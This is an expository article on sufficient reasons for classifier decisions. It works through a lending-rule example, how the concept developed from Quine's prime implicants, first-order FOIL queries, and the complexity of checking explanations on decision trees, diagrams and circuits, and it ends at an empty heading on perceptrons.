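# Sufficient reasons for a classifier's decision as first-order queries

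## What a sufficient reason is

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. For example, a bank may use one to accept or reject loan applications. Each input is a list of feature values, such as whether the applicant has a job or owns a house. People affected by a decision often want to know which features determined it. One exact answer is a sufficient reason, which is a set of the input's own feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take.

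Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets a machine accept and reject papers. The editor might tell an author that the machine rejected the paper because it had more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its other features. The author learns that better prose would not have helped. A shorter paper might still be rejected, because the machine may have had other sufficient reasons for rejecting this one.

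The phrase "whatever values the other features take" amounts to a universal quantifier, the "for all" of formal logic. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) uses this as the basis of FOIL, a first-order logic for querying classifiers.

### Definitions and an example

Most of the theory concerns the simplest case, with two classes and features that are each 0 or 1. A binary classifier on n features is then a Boolean function M: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}. An *instance* is a complete input, a vector of n zeros and ones. An instance x is positive if M(x) = 1 and negative if M(x) = 0.

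A *partial instance* is a vector whose entries are 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ marks an undefined feature. Replacing every ⊥ with 0 or 1 gives a *completion*, so a partial instance with k undefined features has 2ᵏ completions. The *subsumption* relation y ⊆ x holds when x agrees with y on every feature that y defines. For example, (1, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 0), but (1, ⊥) ⊈ (0, 0).

Given a classifier M and an instance x, a partial instance y is a *sufficient reason* for x if

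- y ⊆ x, and
- M(z) = M(x) for every completion z of y.

The second condition makes the reason sufficient for the decision, and the first ensures that the reason applies to the case at hand. Without the first, the bank could tell an applicant who rents that it accepted her because she owns a house.

The function f = x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4)), where ∧ is "and" and ∨ is "or", could be a crude lending rule. The applicant needs a steady job (x1) and either a house (x2) or both savings (x3) and a guarantor (x4). The function accepts the instance (1,1,1,1), an applicant who has all four.

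A partial instance inside (1,1,1,1) is determined by which features it keeps, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidates. Keeping x1 and x2 gives (1,1,⊥,⊥). This is a sufficient reason, because f accepts all four of its completions: (1,1,0,0), (1,1,0,1), (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1). Keeping x1 and x3 gives (1,⊥,1,⊥), which is not a sufficient reason, because f rejects one of its completions, (1,0,1,0). Every choice that leaves out x1 fails. Of the eight that include x1, {x1}, {x1,x3} and {x1,x4} fail, which leaves five sufficient reasons: {x1,x2}, {x1,x3,x4}, {x1,x2,x3}, {x1,x2,x4} and the full set.

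The full set of features is always a sufficient reason, since an instance is its own only completion, but it is uninformative. Two stricter notions have become standard. A *minimal* sufficient reason stops being sufficient if we drop any of its features. A *smallest* sufficient reason has the fewest defined features. For f at (1,1,1,1), the minimal reasons are {x1,x2} and {x1,x3,x4}. Dropping x3 from the latter allows (1,0,0,1), dropping x4 allows (1,0,1,0), and dropping x1 allows (0,1,1,1), all of which f rejects. Every smallest reason is minimal, but a minimal reason may not be smallest, as with {x1,x3,x4}, which has one more feature than {x1,x2}.

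Rejections also have sufficient reasons. At (0,1,1,1), f outputs 0, and the partial instance (0,⊥,⊥,⊥) is a sufficient reason because all eight of its completions have x1 = 0, so f rejects them. No sufficient reason for this instance can leave x1 undefined, because (1,1,1,1), which f accepts, would then be one of its completions. So x1 = 0 is the only minimal reason, and also the smallest. Other rejected instances can have more than one, as (0,0,0,0) does with three minimal reasons: x1 = 0 alone, x2 = x3 = 0, and x2 = x4 = 0.

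### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics behind sufficient reasons predates machine learning. In *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions*, Quine (1952) sought a practical way to find the shortest formula equivalent to a given one. The problem was of some interest to engineers because Claude Shannon had matched logical formulas to switching circuits. An *implicant* of a formula is a conjunction of variables and negated variables that implies it. A *prime implicant* is an implicant that contains no shorter one. Quine showed that any simplest "or" of such conjunctions equivalent to the formula contains only prime implicants.

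Quine also characterised prime implicants in terms that apply almost directly here. If a formula lists its positive instances one by one, a conjunction over its variables is a prime implicant exactly when all its completions (Quine's word) are on the list and no shorter part of the conjunction has the same property.

His routine, applied to f, starts with a list of the five positive instances, 1111, 1110, 1101, 1100 and 1011. Whenever two entries differ only in the value of one variable, the routine adds their common part to the list and ticks both. For example, 1111 and 1011 give x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4. The four entries that begin with 11 merge in pairs, and the results merge again into x1 ∧ x2. When no more merging is possible, the two entries without a tick, x1 ∧ x2 and x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4, are the prime implicants of f. They are also the two minimal reasons found above, because the minimal sufficient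 reasons for a positive instance are those prime implicants of the function that the instance satisfies. For a negative instance, they are those prime implicants of the function's negation that the instance satisfies.

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) extended this to classifiers learned from data. Their classifiers compute the probability of a class given the features and output yes if it is above a threshold, so they map each instance to yes or no. The researchers compiled this map into a decision diagram, a graph of feature tests, and read the explanations off the diagram. They called these *PI-explanations*, where PI stands for prime implicant.

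They informally describe a PI-explanation as the "smallest subset" of features that makes the rest irrelevant, but their formal definition only rules out a sufficient proper subset, so it requires only minimality in the sense above. Their examples show that PI-explanations of the same decision can differ in size. The decision on a student with four good marks on an admissions form has three PI-explanations, one with two features and two with three. In a classifier that guesses a US congressman's party from 16 votes, one Republican's classification has 30 PI-explanations, and the shortest use nine votes.

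Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached the same objects through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. In its logical form, abduction starts with a background theory, a set of hypotheses and an observation, and looks for a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. Here the theory is a logical encoding F of the classifier, the hypotheses are the feature values C of the instance, and the observation is the prediction E. The consistency condition always holds, because the instance satisfies all its own feature values. The task is therefore to find a subset of C that, together with F, entails E. Equivalently, the subset must imply F → E, so the minimal solutions are again prime implicants.

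The abductive approach is more practical than compiling a classifier into a diagram, which can take exponential space. It requires only an encoding of the classifier and a solver that can answer entailment questions about it. Ignatiev and colleagues tried it on neural networks. The approach also works with features that aren't binary. One of their examples takes two integers and outputs 1 unless both are zero or less. At the input (3, 2), it has two minimal explanations, "the first is 3" and "the second is 2". *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) still presents these explanations as logic-based abduction with a minimality condition.

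Darwiche and Hirth brought the name "sufficient reason" into this literature in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), renaming the PI-explanation to make room for related notions. Their *complete reason* is the disjunction of all the minimal reasons for a decision, and a feature value is *necessary* if it appears in every one of them. For f at (1,1,1,1), x1 = 1 is the only necessary value. They prove that changing a single necessary value always flips the decision, though changing several at once may not. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) traces the term "sufficient reason" to the 2020 paper, but Darwiche and Hirth point to an earlier use by Felix Lindner and Katrin Möllney in 2019, in work on moral judgments.

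These papers use "sufficient reason" in two senses. Darwiche and Hirth define a sufficient reason as minimal, and *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) follows them. Barceló and colleagues and the FOIL paper use the term for any partial instance that meets the two conditions above, minimal or not. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) avoid the ambiguity with the terms weak abductive explanation, abductive explanation and minimum abductive explanation. From here on, "sufficient reason" has the broad sense, which is more convenient for logic because minimality then becomes a separate condition with its own quantifier.

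| Concept | Other names | For f at (1,1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | Weak abductive explanation | Five, including the whole instance |
| Minimal sufficient reason | PI-explanation, prime implicant explanation, abductive explanation; "sufficient reason" in Darwiche and Hirth | {x1,x2} and {x1,x3,x4} |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Minimum sufficient reason, minimum or cardinality-minimal abductive explanation | {x1,x2} |

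Even "subsumes" has opposite meanings in different papers. In Quine and in FOIL, the longer conjunction subsumes the shorter, whereas in Darwiche and Hirth, the shorter subsumes the longer.

### Ways of writing a classifier down

Whether y is a sufficient reason for x depends only on the function M, but the work needed to check this depends on how M is represented. A full table of outputs would make the answer easy to look up, but with 50 features the table has about 10¹⁵ rows. Real classifiers are represented more compactly, and the results on sufficient reasons involve five of these representations.

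A *decision tree* has a feature test at each internal node, with one branch for 0 and one for 1, and a class at each leaf. No path tests the same feature twice. The tree for f first tests x1, and x1 = 0 leads to a negative leaf. If x1 = 1, it tests x2, and x2 = 1 leads to a positive leaf. If x2 = 0, it tests x3, and x3 = 0 leads to a negative leaf. If x3 = 1, it tests x4, where 0 leads to a negative leaf and 1 leads to a positive leaf.

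The tests along an instance's path always form a sufficient reason, since any instance that agrees on them lands in the same leaf, but that reason may not be minimal. For example, the instance (1,0,1,1) passes through all four tests, but {x1,x3,x4} is sufficient without x2.

An *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD) also consists of tests, but its branches may merge at a shared node, and every path must test the features in the same order. Merging the equal leaves of the tree for f turns it into an OBDD with four tests and two leaves. Arenas and colleagues cite results that some OBDDs have no equivalent decision tree of polynomial size, and vice versa. Decision trees and OBDDs are both special cases of the *free* binary decision diagram (FBDD), in which branches may merge and the order of tests may vary, but no path may test the same feature twice.

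The *deterministic decomposable circuit* (d-DNNF, where NNF stands for negation normal form) is more general still. It consists of "and" and "or" gates, with negation only directly on variables, and obeys two restrictions. The inputs of an "and" gate share no variables, and no instance makes more than one input of an "or" gate true. The formula for f breaks the second restriction because x2 and (x3 ∧ x4) can both be true. Rewriting it as x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (¬x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4)) fixes this.

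The restrictions make counting easy because one can multiply counts at the "and" gates and add them at the "or" gates. Over x2, x3 and x4, the input x2 covers four assignments and ¬x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4 covers one, so there are five positive instances with x1 = 1, as in Quine's list. To turn an OBDD or a decision tree into a d-DNNF of similar size, one replaces each test of a variable x by (x ∧ A) ∨ (¬x ∧ B), where A and B are the circuits for its two branches.

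A *perceptron* is a linear classifier. It has a weight for each feature and a threshold t, and it accepts an instance when the weights of the features set to 1 add up to at least t. For example, weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 5 compute f. There are many functions a perceptron cannot compute, such as "exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1". A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) is a neural network that stacks layers of weighted sums. It replaces negative values with zero between layers (ReLU) and compares the final sum with a threshold. With enough units it can compute any Boolean function, but it is hard to tell from the weights which one it computes.

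### The complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the input. Here the input is the description of the classifier and any instances the question mentions. Adding a bound turns an optimisation problem into a yes-or-no question, so the problem of finding a smallest sufficient reason becomes the question of whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features.

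The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in a number of steps polynomial in the input size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* recounts that Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed this as the criterion for feasible computation in the 1960s. The criterion is imperfect, since under it even a running time of n¹⁰⁰⁰ is feasible.

A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that one can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. "Does this classifier accept any instance?" is in NP for all five forms above, because an accepted instance certifies a "yes". "Does it accept every instance?" is in coNP, because a rejected instance certifies a "no". NP questions have the form "there exists an object that passes this test" and coNP questions have the form "every object passes this test", where the objects have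 polynomial length and the test runs in polynomial time.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. The standard NP-complete problem is SAT, which asks whether some assignment of truth values makes a propositional formula true. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would put all of NP into P. Hardly anyone expects this, but no one has ruled it out. Hardness concerns the worst case, and existing programs quickly solve large families of SAT instances that arise in practice.

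To go beyond NP, we can give an algorithm an *NP oracle*, a subroutine that answers any question in NP in a single step. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy includes the classes Σ2 and Π2. Σ2 contains questions of the form "there exists u such that for all v, an easy test succeeds", and Π2 contains questions of the form "for all u there exists v such that an easy test succeeds". For f, "can we set x1 and x2 so that f accepts whatever x3 and x4 are?" has the Σ2 form, and the answer is yes, because setting both x1 and x2 to 1 works. "Whatever x1 and x2 are, can we set x3 and x4 so that f accepts?" has the Π2 form, and the answer is no, because no such setting exists when x1 = 0.

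Barceló and colleagues define Σ2 equivalently as NP with an NP oracle: one guesses u and asks the oracle whether any v makes the test fail. Further alternations between "there exists" and "for all" give Σ3, Π3 and the higher levels of the hierarchy. Researchers commonly believe, again without proof, that every level is strictly larger than the one below.

The quantifiers in a question give only an upper bound on its complexity class. "Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?" has the Σ2 form, with a "there exists" over partial instances followed by a "for all" over completions. But if the classifier is represented in a way that lets us check the "for all" part in polynomial time, the question is in NP.

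## The query as a first-order formula over a model

To check a sufficient reason, we need to know which instances the classifier accepts and which partial instances are contained in which others. The rest of the definition uses only logical vocabulary such as "and", "if" and "for every". FOIL can express the definition because it is first-order logic with two predicates, Pos for acceptance and ⊆ for subsumption.

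### The structure that gives formulas their meaning

A first-order formula is true or false in a *structure*, which consists of a set of objects, called the *domain*, and a record of which objects satisfy each predicate. For a classifier M with n features, Arenas and colleagues take the domain to be {0,1,⊥}ⁿ, the set of all 3ⁿ partial instances, including the complete ones. Pos(x) is true if x has no undefined features and M(x) = 1, and ⊆ is subsumption, as before.

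For the lending rule f = x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4)), the domain has 3⁴ = 81 objects. Pos is true of the five instances that f accepts. The relation x ⊆ y holds for 5⁴ = 625 of the 6,561 ordered pairs, because each feature allows five combinations: x has ⊥ and y has any of the three entries, or both have 0, or both have 1. All classifiers with four features share this domain and ⊆, so they can differ only in Pos.

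The basic formulas are Pos(x), x ⊆ y and x = y. Larger formulas combine them with ¬ ("not"), ∧, ∨, → ("if … then"), ↔ ("if and only if") and the quantifiers ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all"). The formula ∃x φ is true if at least one object in the domain makes φ true, and ∀x φ is true if every object does. The notation M ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the structure for M.

A variable such as x now stands for a whole vector, whereas x1 to x4 are single features. For example, the formula ∃x Pos(x) is true if M accepts at least one instance. With 50 features, its single quantifier ranges over about 7 × 10²³ partial instances, so even a very short formula can take a lot of computation to evaluate. The formula contains no names for features, so it applies unchanged to a classifier with 4 features or 400.

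Arenas stresses in *A data management approach to explainable AI* that this structure only defines what formulas mean. An evaluation algorithm has to work directly on the tree, circuit or weights, without building the structure. The decision tree for f has four tests and five leaves, while the structure has 81 objects and 625 pairs, and the gap can grow exponentially with the number of features. The FOIL paper treats avoiding a run through the whole space as its main technical challenge. Since formulas depend on M only through Pos, a decision tree and an OBDD for the same function satisfy the same formulas, but the computation needed to check them differs.

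### From Full to MinimalSR

Pos is false of every partial instance with an undefined feature, so ¬Pos(x) does not mean that M rejects x. For f, ¬Pos is true of 76 objects: the 11 instances that f rejects and the 65 partial instances with at least one ⊥. The formula ∃y ¬Pos(y) is true even for a classifier that accepts everything, because (⊥,…,⊥) satisfies ¬Pos. To express rejection, we need a way to state that a vector is complete:

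Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y)

A vector is complete exactly when no other vector extends it. For example, (1,1,⊥,⊥) is not complete because (1,1,0,⊥) extends it. The correct formula for "M rejects some instance" is then ∃y (Full(y) ∧ ¬Pos(y)).

With Full, we can express that the classifier accepts every completion of x:

AllPos(x) = ∀y ((x ⊆ y ∧ Full(y)) → Pos(y))

To express that it rejects every completion, we replace Pos with ¬Pos:

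AllNeg(x) = ∀y ((x ⊆ y ∧ Full(y)) → ¬Pos(y))

AllPos needs Full. Every x extends itself, so without Full the formula would require Pos(x) and would be false for any x with an undefined feature. AllNeg works without Full because incomplete vectors automatically satisfy ¬Pos, and Arenas and colleagues omit it there.

AllNeg is not the negation of AllPos, because both are false of a partial instance that has completions of both classes. For f, AllPos is true of 11 of the 81 partial instances, AllNeg is true of 37, and both are false of the other 33.

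The definition of a sufficient reason now becomes a formula with two free variables, x for the instance and y for the proposed reason:

SR(x,y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z [(y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z))]

Full(x) ensures that x is an input the classifier classifies. Without it, x = (1,1,⊥,⊥) would count as rejected, since Pos is false of it. The other two parts are the two conditions in the original definition.

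For f, SR(x,y) holds when x = (1,1,1,1) and y = (1,1,⊥,⊥). Full(x) and y ⊆ x are both true. The quantified variable z ranges over all 81 partial instances, of which nine extend y and four of those are complete. For the other 77, the "if" part is false, so the implication is true. As we saw earlier, f accepts all four completions, and it also accepts x, so the implication is true for them too.

Now let y = (1,⊥,⊥,1), which specifies only the applicant's job and guarantor. Again y ⊆ x, and y has four completions. The classifier accepts (1,1,1,1), (1,1,0,1) and (1,0,1,1), but it rejects (1,0,0,1), an applicant with a job and a guarantor but no house or savings. With z = (1,0,0,1), Pos(x) is true and Pos(z) is false, so the "for all" condition fails and SR(x,y) is false.

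Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023), in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, write the same condition with AllPos and AllNeg:

SR(x,y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ (Pos(x) → AllPos(y)) ∧ (¬Pos(x) → AllNeg(y))

The two versions are equivalent because Pos(x) does not depend on z. If Pos(x) is true, then Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z) reduces to Pos(z), and the quantified part becomes AllPos(y). If Pos(x) is false, the biconditional reduces to ¬Pos(z), and the quantified part becomes AllNeg(y). The version with AllPos and AllNeg is convenient for algorithms because procedures for these two formulas are enough to check any proposed reason.

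Minimality requires that no proper part of y is itself a sufficient reason. Writing z ⊂ y for z ⊆ y ∧ ¬(y ⊆ z), we get:

MinimalSR(x,y) = SR(x,y) ∧ ∀z (z ⊂ y → ¬SR(x,z))

Let x = (1,1,1,1) and y = (1,1,⊥,⊥). None of the three proper parts of y is a sufficient reason, because f rejects the completion (1,0,0,0) of (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), the completion (0,1,0,0) of (⊥,1,⊥,⊥) and the completion (0,0,0,0) of (⊥,⊥,⊥,⊥). So MinimalSR(x,y) holds. If instead y = (1,1,1,⊥), SR(x,y) holds but MinimalSR(x,y) fails, because the proper part (1,1,⊥,⊥) is also a sufficient reason.

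Arenas and colleagues proved that FOIL has no formula for smallest reasons, even if the classifiers are all decision trees.

### Free variables as parameters

A formula without free variables, such as ∃x Pos(x), describes the classifier as a whole. A formula with free variables becomes true or false once we supply a partial instance for each one. FOIL has no names for features, so formulas refer to specific features through these partial instances. Suppose a bank's classifier has seven features, where the fifth is "has children" and the sixth is "is married". Arenas and colleagues use the formula ∃x (Pos(x) ∧ u ⊆ x) with u = (⊥,⊥,⊥,⊥,0,1,⊥) to find out whether the bank could ever lend to a married person without children. Supplying a different u gives a question about other features.

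Parameters can also pick out a set of features S regardless of their values. For this, one supplies two vectors, u with 0 at every feature in S and v with 1 at every feature in S, both undefined elsewhere. The formula

Match(x,y,u,v) = ∀z [(z ⊆ u ∨ z ⊆ v) → (z ⊆ x ↔ z ⊆ y)]

is true if x and y contain exactly the same parts of u and the same parts of v. They then have the same zeros and the same ones within S, so they agree on S.

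Arenas and colleagues use Match to express a notion of bias that they take from Darwiche and Hirth. A decision on x is *biased* if changing only protected features, such as gender or marital status, could reverse it. With S as the set of unprotected features, the formula is:

BiasedDecision(x,u,v) = Full(x) ∧ ∃y [Full(y) ∧ Match(x,y,u,v) ∧ (Pos(x) ↔ ¬Pos(y))]

If owning a house were protected in the lending example, S would contain x1, x3 and x4, so u = (0,⊥,0,0) and v = (1,⊥,1,1). The decision on (1,1,1,0) is biased because f accepts it but rejects (1,0,1,0), which differs only in x2. The decision on (1,1,1,1) is not biased, because f also accepts (1,0,1,1). The researchers offer this notion of bias as an example of what FOIL can express, and note that it does not cover many other forms of bias.

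### The evaluation problem

Each formula φ(x₁,…,xₖ) and class C of classifiers, such as decision trees or perceptrons, define an evaluation problem Eval(φ, C). Given a classifier M from C and partial instances e₁,…,eₖ, the problem is to decide whether M ⊨ φ(e₁,…,eₖ).

*Data complexity* measures how hard a formula is to evaluate when the formula stays fixed and the input, here the classifier and the partial instances, grows. The concept comes from database theory, where a short query runs on a large body of data. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas and colleagues argue that it suits explanations, because a notion of explanation corresponds to one formula that people apply to many models and inputs. A formula such as SR has a fixed number of quantifiers, so work that depends only on the formula adds a constant factor, however large.

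How hard a query is to evaluate depends on the class C as well as the formula. Take ∃x Pos(x) again, and suppose that the classifiers are propositional formulas. If each is an "and" of clauses, where a clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, evaluating the query is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. If each is instead an "or" of conjunctions, the query is easy to evaluate, because the classifier accepts some input exactly when at least one conjunction does not contain both a variable and its negation.

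### Verifying, deciding existence and computing

Eval(SR, C) is a verification problem, since its input includes both the instance and the proposed reason. A user who has only the instance may want to know whether a certain kind of reason exists, or to find one.

Deciding whether an instance has a sufficient reason is trivial, because the whole instance is one, but the question becomes interesting with further conditions. For example, two accepted applicants x and x′ have a common sufficient reason if ∃y (SR(x,y) ∧ SR(x′,y)) is true. The formula is true for (1,1,1,1) and (1,1,0,0), with y = (1,1,⊥,⊥). It is false for (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,1), because any common reason would have to lie inside (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), the part they share, and f rejects its completion (1,0,0,0).

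The computation problem takes the classifier and the parameters as input and outputs a partial instance that satisfies the formula, or "no" if none exists. Computing can be easier than verifying. An algorithm can compute a sufficient reason by returning the instance itself, whereas verifying a shorter proposed reason may require searching through its completions.

In general, an algorithm that can decide whether an answer exists can also be used to compute one. Arenas and colleagues build the answer one feature at a time, starting from w = (⊥,…,⊥) and ensuring that w can always be extended to some answer. For each feature, their method checks whether an answer extends w with that feature set to 0 and, if not, whether one does with it set to 1. If both checks fail, every remaining answer leaves the feature undefined, so it stays undefined in w. For n features, the method computes a complete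 answer with at most 2n existence checks.

For MinimalSR with f and x = (1,1,1,1), the check for 0 always fails because a reason must match x on every feature it defines. The check for 1 succeeds for the first feature because both minimal reasons include it, and for the second because {x1,x2} is a minimal reason. No minimal reason contains both x2 and x3, or both x2 and x4, so the method leaves the last two features undefined and returns (1,1,⊥,⊥).

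The existence checks may be computationally hard. Checking whether some y satisfies φ adds an ∃ in front of φ, so if verifying φ already requires a "for all" over completions, the existence question has the "there exists … for all" form of Σ2.

### Which quantifiers to count

The number of alternations between ∃ and ∀ gives an upper bound on complexity, so it's tempting to write out a formula in full, move its quantifiers to the front and count. For SR this gives a misleading result. With Full(z) written out, the quantified part becomes:

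∀z [(y ⊆ z ∧ ∀w (z ⊆ w → z = w)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z))]

The inner ∀w is in the "if" part of an implication. Moving it to the front turns it into ∃w, since an implication is true if its "if" part fails, and "for all w" fails as soon as one w is a counterexample. The result is:

∀z ∃w [(y ⊆ z ∧ (z ⊆ w → z = w)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z))]

SR is in coNP for any representation that lets us compute M(z) in polynomial time. The formula now has the form "for all z there exists w", which by itself would place SR in Π2. However, w is used only to show that z is incomplete, and we can check that directly by looking for a ⊥ in z, so only the "for all" remains. If SR(x,y) fails although x is complete and y ⊆ x, one completion of y with the wrong class, such as (1,0,0,1) above, is enough to prove it.

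BiasedDecision is in NP, although its expanded formula has the form of a Σ2 question, with an ∃y followed by the universal quantifiers inside Full and Match. Full and Match can each be checked in one pass over the vectors, so a suitable y is a short certificate.

Counting quantifiers mechanically gives AllPos and AllNeg different forms. Written without Full, AllNeg has a single ∀, while AllPos has ∀ followed by ∃. The forms differ only because Pos is defined to be false of incomplete vectors. On decision trees the two questions are equally hard, since swapping the two classes at the leaves turns either question into the other.

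We also cannot remove the problem by rewriting Full with only existential quantifiers. Arenas and colleagues prove this with two classifiers that reject everything, one with a single feature and one with two. The objects in the smaller structure are (⊥), (0) and (1), and Full is true of (0). The larger structure contains an exact copy of the smaller one, consisting of (⊥,⊥), (0,⊥) and (1,⊥). Suppose a formula uses only existential quantifiers, none of them under a negation. If it is true of (0), the objects that make it true have counterparts in the copy, so it is also true of (0,⊥). But (0,⊥) is incomplete, so the formula cannot define Full. The researchers therefore add Full as a basic predicate when they study formulas with only one kind of quantifier.

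Arenas and colleagues call predicates like Full and Match *syntactic*. They depend only on the entries of the vectors, so they are true of the same vectors whatever the classifier does. Some have long definitions. *EXPLAINER* uses six auxiliary predicates, each with its own quantifiers, to express "x and y define the same features" with ⊆ alone, but checking whether two vectors satisfy this condition takes one pass over them.

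In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas and colleagues prove that any fixed formula built from the syntactic predicate ⊆ takes polynomial time to evaluate, however many quantifiers it has. This still holds if the formula can also compare how many features two vectors define.

The proof replaces vectors with counts. If we write k vectors under one another, each feature becomes a column with one of 3ᵏ patterns. Such a formula cannot distinguish one feature from another, so its truth depends only on how many columns have each pattern. For example, Full(x) means that x has no ⊥ entries, and x ⊆ y means that no column has 0 or 1 in x and a different entry in y. Quantifying over another vector means choosing, for each pattern, how many of its columns receive 0, 1 or ⊥. This requires choosing a few numbers no larger than n instead of searching through 3ⁿ vectors.

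Statements about such numbers belong to *Presburger arithmetic*, the theory of the natural numbers with addition and order. Every formula in a standard version of this theory has a quantifier-free equivalent. For a fixed query, one can find this equivalent once and then evaluate it by counting columns, so evaluation takes polynomial time. General methods of this kind can still be impractical. For decision trees, Arenas and colleagues implemented only part of their query languages because some queries needed a polynomial-time subroutine with a prohibitively large constant factor. A direct scan is enough for simple predicates such as Full.

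To estimate a query's difficulty, we should treat its syntactic parts as single symbols and count only the quantifiers whose evaluation depends on the classifier. AllPos, AllNeg and SR each have one, a "for all" over completions. MinimalSR adds an alternation by requiring that, for every proper part z of y, some completion of z has a different class from x. Both of these quantifiers count, because whether z is sufficient depends on the classifier. The count gives only an upper bound, because it ignores how the sufficiency of one part affects the sufficiency of another.

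## Checking a proposed reason: one universal quantifier

To evaluate SR(x,y), we first check that x is complete and that y ⊆ x, which takes one pass over the two vectors. We then check the "for all" condition, that every completion of y gets the same decision as x. If y leaves k features undefined, trying every completion takes 2ᵏ runs of the classifier, about a million for k = 20.

A single completion in the other class refutes y, so the problem is in coNP for any model that runs in polynomial time, including all five representations described earlier. A "yes" answer has no obvious certificate of this kind, because it is a claim about all 2ᵏ completions.

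Some representations allow a much faster check. The first step is *conditioning*, which fixes the features that y defines and leaves a smaller classifier on the k free features. Since x is itself a completion of y, y is sufficient exactly when the smaller classifier gives the same output everywhere. As before, the check is AllPos(y) if M accepts x and AllNeg(y) if M rejects it. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas and colleagues trace the two predicates to knowledge compilation, a field that translates Boolean functions into forms that make such questions easy to answer.

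### Decision trees and decision diagrams

To condition a decision tree on y, Barceló and colleagues take every node that tests a feature defined in y and delete its branch for the opposite value. Then y is a sufficient reason exactly when all the leaves still reachable from the root have the same class.

For the lending rule f, y = (1,⊥,1,1) keeps the applicant's job, savings and guarantor. In the tree for f, the procedure deletes the 0-branches at x1, x3 and x4 and leaves both branches at x2. We can still reach two leaves, one through x2 = 1 and the other through x2 = 0, x3 = 1 and x4 = 1. Both are positive, so y is a sufficient reason for (1,1,1,1).

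If we drop x3, y becomes (1,⊥,⊥,1). This allows the 0-branch at x3 again, which leads to a negative leaf. The path to that leaf sets x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0. Taking x4 = 1 from y gives (1,0,0,1), the same counterexample as before.

We can always turn a reachable leaf into a completion in this way, because no path tests a feature twice, so the values along a path never conflict. A feature that the path skips takes its value from y, or any value if y leaves it undefined.

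The same procedure works on OBDDs and FBDDs, where branches may merge. Merging can create exponentially many paths, but a graph search visits each node only once, so the check takes time linear in the size of the diagram. Barceló and colleagues point out that this result predates the work on explanations and appears in Darwiche and Marquis's *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002) as the "implicant check". In the FOIL paper, Arenas and colleagues prove that a fixed query takes polynomial time on decision trees and OBDDs if it uses only Pos and ⊆ and all its quantifiers are universal, with none under a negation. AllNeg has this form, but SR does not, because it also needs Full. However, some universal queries that treat Full, AllPos and AllNeg as basic predicates are intractable on both kinds of model unless P = NP.

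The ban on repeated tests is essential. Without it, a diagram can represent any formula in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF), an "and" of clauses. The diagram tests the variables of each clause until one makes the clause true, then moves on to the next clause, and it rejects as soon as a clause fails. This diagram is about as large as the formula, but a path to its positive leaf may require x1 = 0 in one clause and x1 = 1 in another, and no instance can follow such a path. Deciding whether any instance reaches the positive leaf is then the satisfiability problem, so AllNeg is coNP-complete for these diagrams. A similar construction with an "or" of conjunctions shows that AllPos is coNP-complete too.

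### Deterministic decomposable circuits

For a d-DNNF circuit, we can compute the fraction of y's completions that the circuit accepts. We replace the defined features by their values, 0 or 1, and give each free variable and its negation the fraction 1/2. We then multiply the fractions at "and" gates and add them at "or" gates, as we did earlier with counts. If the output gate has fraction 1, AllPos(y) is true, and if it has fraction 0, AllNeg(y) is true. Otherwise, y has completions of both classes.

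The circuit for f is x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (¬x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4)). With y = (1,⊥,⊥,1), the "or" gate's inputs x2 and ¬x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4 have fractions 1/2 and 1/2 · 1/2 · 1 = 1/4. The output gate therefore has fraction 3/4, so f rejects one of the four completions. With y = (1,⊥,1,1), both inputs have fraction 1/2. These add up to 1, so y is sufficient.

AllNeg needs only one of the two restrictions on the circuit, that the inputs of each "and" gate share no variables. To find out whether any completion satisfies the circuit, we mark an "and" gate as satisfiable if all its inputs are, and an "or" gate if at least one input is. Under this restriction, the marking is correct even if several inputs of an "or" gate can be true together.

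AllPos does depend on the restriction on "or" gates. The formula x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4) violates this restriction. Adding the fractions gives 3/4, although only five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, because the addition counts the assignment x2 = x3 = x4 = 1 twice. According to Darwiche and Marquis, no polynomial-time method can replace the addition for circuits without this restriction, unless P = NP.

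Counting can also test several proposed reasons at once. *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models* describes a method that traverses a d-DNNF circuit twice to obtain the count for every way of adding, removing or flipping a single fixed value. Two traversals are therefore enough to test y and every partial instance formed by dropping one feature from y.

### Perceptrons and the worst completion

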